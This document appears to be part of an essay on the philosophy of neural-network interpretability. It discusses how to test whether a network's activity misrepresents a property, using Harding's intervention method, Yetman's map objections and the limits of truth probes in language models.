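One reply from readers of Wentworth and Petersen's dialogue was that interpretability researchers only need to know what a network will do, and calling some of a unit's responses errors doesn't change their effects. This is true of a finished network, but someone who plans to train it further also needs to know which responses the training is likely to remove. Labelling all the responses as parts of one mixed meaning doesn't help predict that.

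Another reader proposed that a horse pattern is mistaken if it leads to bad predictions. Suppose the light comes on and the animal is a cow. If the network had confidently predicted a horse, it was wrong. If it had assigned equal probability to brown fur and black-and-white patches, the pattern may mean "horse or cow at night." This test is useful and resembles the test of whether the searcher stops for a buffalo. But it requires a network that makes predictions, and the simulated agent only runs or stays.

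A third reply is an objection to the appeal to training. If none of an animal's ancestors ever saw a cow at night, natural selection never worked against responding to one, so it is hard to see why the response should count as a malfunction. Similarly, the agent never met a bare patch in training. A defender of the historical standard can answer that lions contributed to the success of running and bare patches did not, but Neander would not accept this answer.

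One reader suggested training small networks that have to rely on imperfect detectors because their input is noisy and one kind of error carries a larger penalty than the other. Researchers could then check whether their methods classify false alarms as false alarms. The agent's penalties of 20 points and 1 point would suit this experiment if the experimenter also blurred the pictures.

### Correcting the activity

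Harding proposes a way to test for individual errors. On her account, three conditions matter when we say that a pattern of activity in a language model represents a property.

- The activity carries information about the property.
- The model uses this information to perform its task.
- The activity could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

A probe that works on new inputs shows that the activity carries information about the property. To show that the model uses that information, the experimenter changes the activity so that probes can no longer read the property clearly, again checking that their readings of other properties barely change. The output should then get worse in a way that fits the property.

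Suppose that after "the man with the children", a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the experimenter removes the model's information about whether the subject is singular or plural, the two verbs should become about equally probable. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the experimenter has probably disturbed something else.

To test for misrepresentation, the experimenter changes the activity so that the probes read the property correctly. If the output improves in a way that fits the property, the original activity misrepresented it. Harding imagines that the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. If the reason is that its activity represents "waltzes" as a verb, then changing the activity so that it represents the word as a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

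Copying in the activity from another sentence would be a weaker test, because that activity might be wrong too.

We can apply Harding's test to the agent and the bare patch. If the property is "lion", the correct reading is "no lion", so the experimenter sets the escape unit to 0. The agent then stays and saves 1 point, which suggests that the unit wrongly represented a lion. If the property is "patch", the unit was already correct, and the agent wasted a point because of how it used the signal. The trial fits both descriptions. Harding accepts that when two properties occur together in training and we can't change the information about one without changing the other, it may be indeterminate which one the activity represents.

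She also distinguishes cases where the network fails to produce the activity properly from cases where it works as before but the environment has changed. The bare patch is a change in the environment, and theorists who follow Neander would usually deny that such cases are misrepresentations.

The result also depends on the task, which Harding chooses instead of deriving it from the network's history. Suppose we change the score so that the agent gains 2 points whenever it runs from a patch. Setting the unit to 0 now makes the score worse, so the unit no longer counts as misrepresenting a lion, though the network is the same. This dependence is acceptable if we only want to explain why a model fails at a task we set it, but then the result doesn't show that the unit is mistaken independently of our interest in the task.

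Yetman rejects this dependence on a task. A map of Toronto helps to explain how its owner gets between any two places in the city, so it would be odd to say that it represents the city only for one journey. He also leaves misrepresentation out of his conditions, because whether a representation is correct does not settle whether its user succeeds. Someone who consistently reads an accurate map the wrong way round will get lost, while a driver who uses only the highways will do well with a map that gets everything except the highways wrong.

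Harding's test gives the right result for the accurate map, because there is nothing on it to correct. The highway map is a problem for her definition. Correcting its side streets wouldn't help this driver, so on her definition the map doesn't misrepresent them for this task, even though it shows them incorrectly. If correcting the activity doesn't improve the output, that is therefore weak evidence that the activity was correct.

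### Truth, or what people commonly say

A probe that seems to detect truth in a language model may instead detect what people commonly say, since much of it is true. The truth probes that Levinstein and Herrmann criticised in 2023 did badly on negated statements, sometimes worse than chance.

An example with invented numbers helps interpret that result. Suppose a probe classifies 1,000 statements. Of the 500 true ones, people often state 450 and rarely state the other 50. Of the 500 false ones, they often state 50 and rarely state the other 450. We put "not" into every statement, which makes the true ones false and the false ones true, and assume that people rarely state any of the new versions.

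| What the probe follows (invented) | Correct on the original statements | Correct on the negated statements |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 100% | 100% |
| How often people say the whole sentence | 90% | 50% |
| How often people put the words together, ignoring "not" | 90% | 10% |

A probe that tracks whether a sentence is commonly said would classify all the negated statements as false. Half of them are false, so its accuracy would fall to chance but not below. Results below chance fit better with a probe that ignores "not". The 2023 results were therefore good evidence that some probes weren't detecting truth, but they don't show that those probes were detecting whether a sentence is commonly said.

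In 2025, Herrmann and Levinstein set out conditions for attributing beliefs to a language model. As Yetman describes them, the model must have an internal state that carries information about truth and meets requirements of accuracy, coherence and uniformity. The model must also tend to use this state as a belief when determining what to write.

Requiring coherence would rule out a state that simply tracks how often people say a sentence, because it would mark both a sentence and its negation as false if people rarely said either. It wouldn't rule out a state that tracks whether people say a sentence more often than its negation. That state could usually be accurate, and the model could use it to write convincing text. To distinguish it from a state that tracks truth, an experimenter needs to test it on popular myths and on true statements that most people deny.

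Work from 2026 gives another reason for caution with large models. According to Landau and Keren, Gröger and colleagues proved that the larger a model is, the more accidental correlations are possible between its activity and a property. When Gröger's group controlled for this, many of the similarities that Huh and colleagues had found between models disappeared, though some that were more local remained.

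A unit can match a set of labels by chance. If it switches on and off at random, the chance that it separates ten labelled statements perfectly, by being on for the true ones and off for the false ones or the reverse, is 2/2¹⁰, or 1 in 512. Among 51,200 such units, we should expect a hundred to do this. Testing on new statements soon exposes these accidents, but it won't reveal that a signal tracks how common a sentence is, rather than whether it is true, if common sentences are usually true in the new set too.

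Even a probe that passed all these tests would not show whether the model's state is mistaken about a particular myth. Suppose the probe reads the state as "true" for the claim that people use only ten per cent of their brains, and an experimenter uses Harding's method to change the state so that the probe reads "false". The original state counts as misrepresenting the claim if this change improves performance on the model's task. The change should improve performance if the task is to answer questions truthfully, but will probably worsen it if the task is to predict the next token in a text that repeats the myth. It will also worsen the score if raters who believe the myth judge the answers. Many language models learn first from text and then from human ratings, so their training history alone can support more than one of these tasks as the standard for error.
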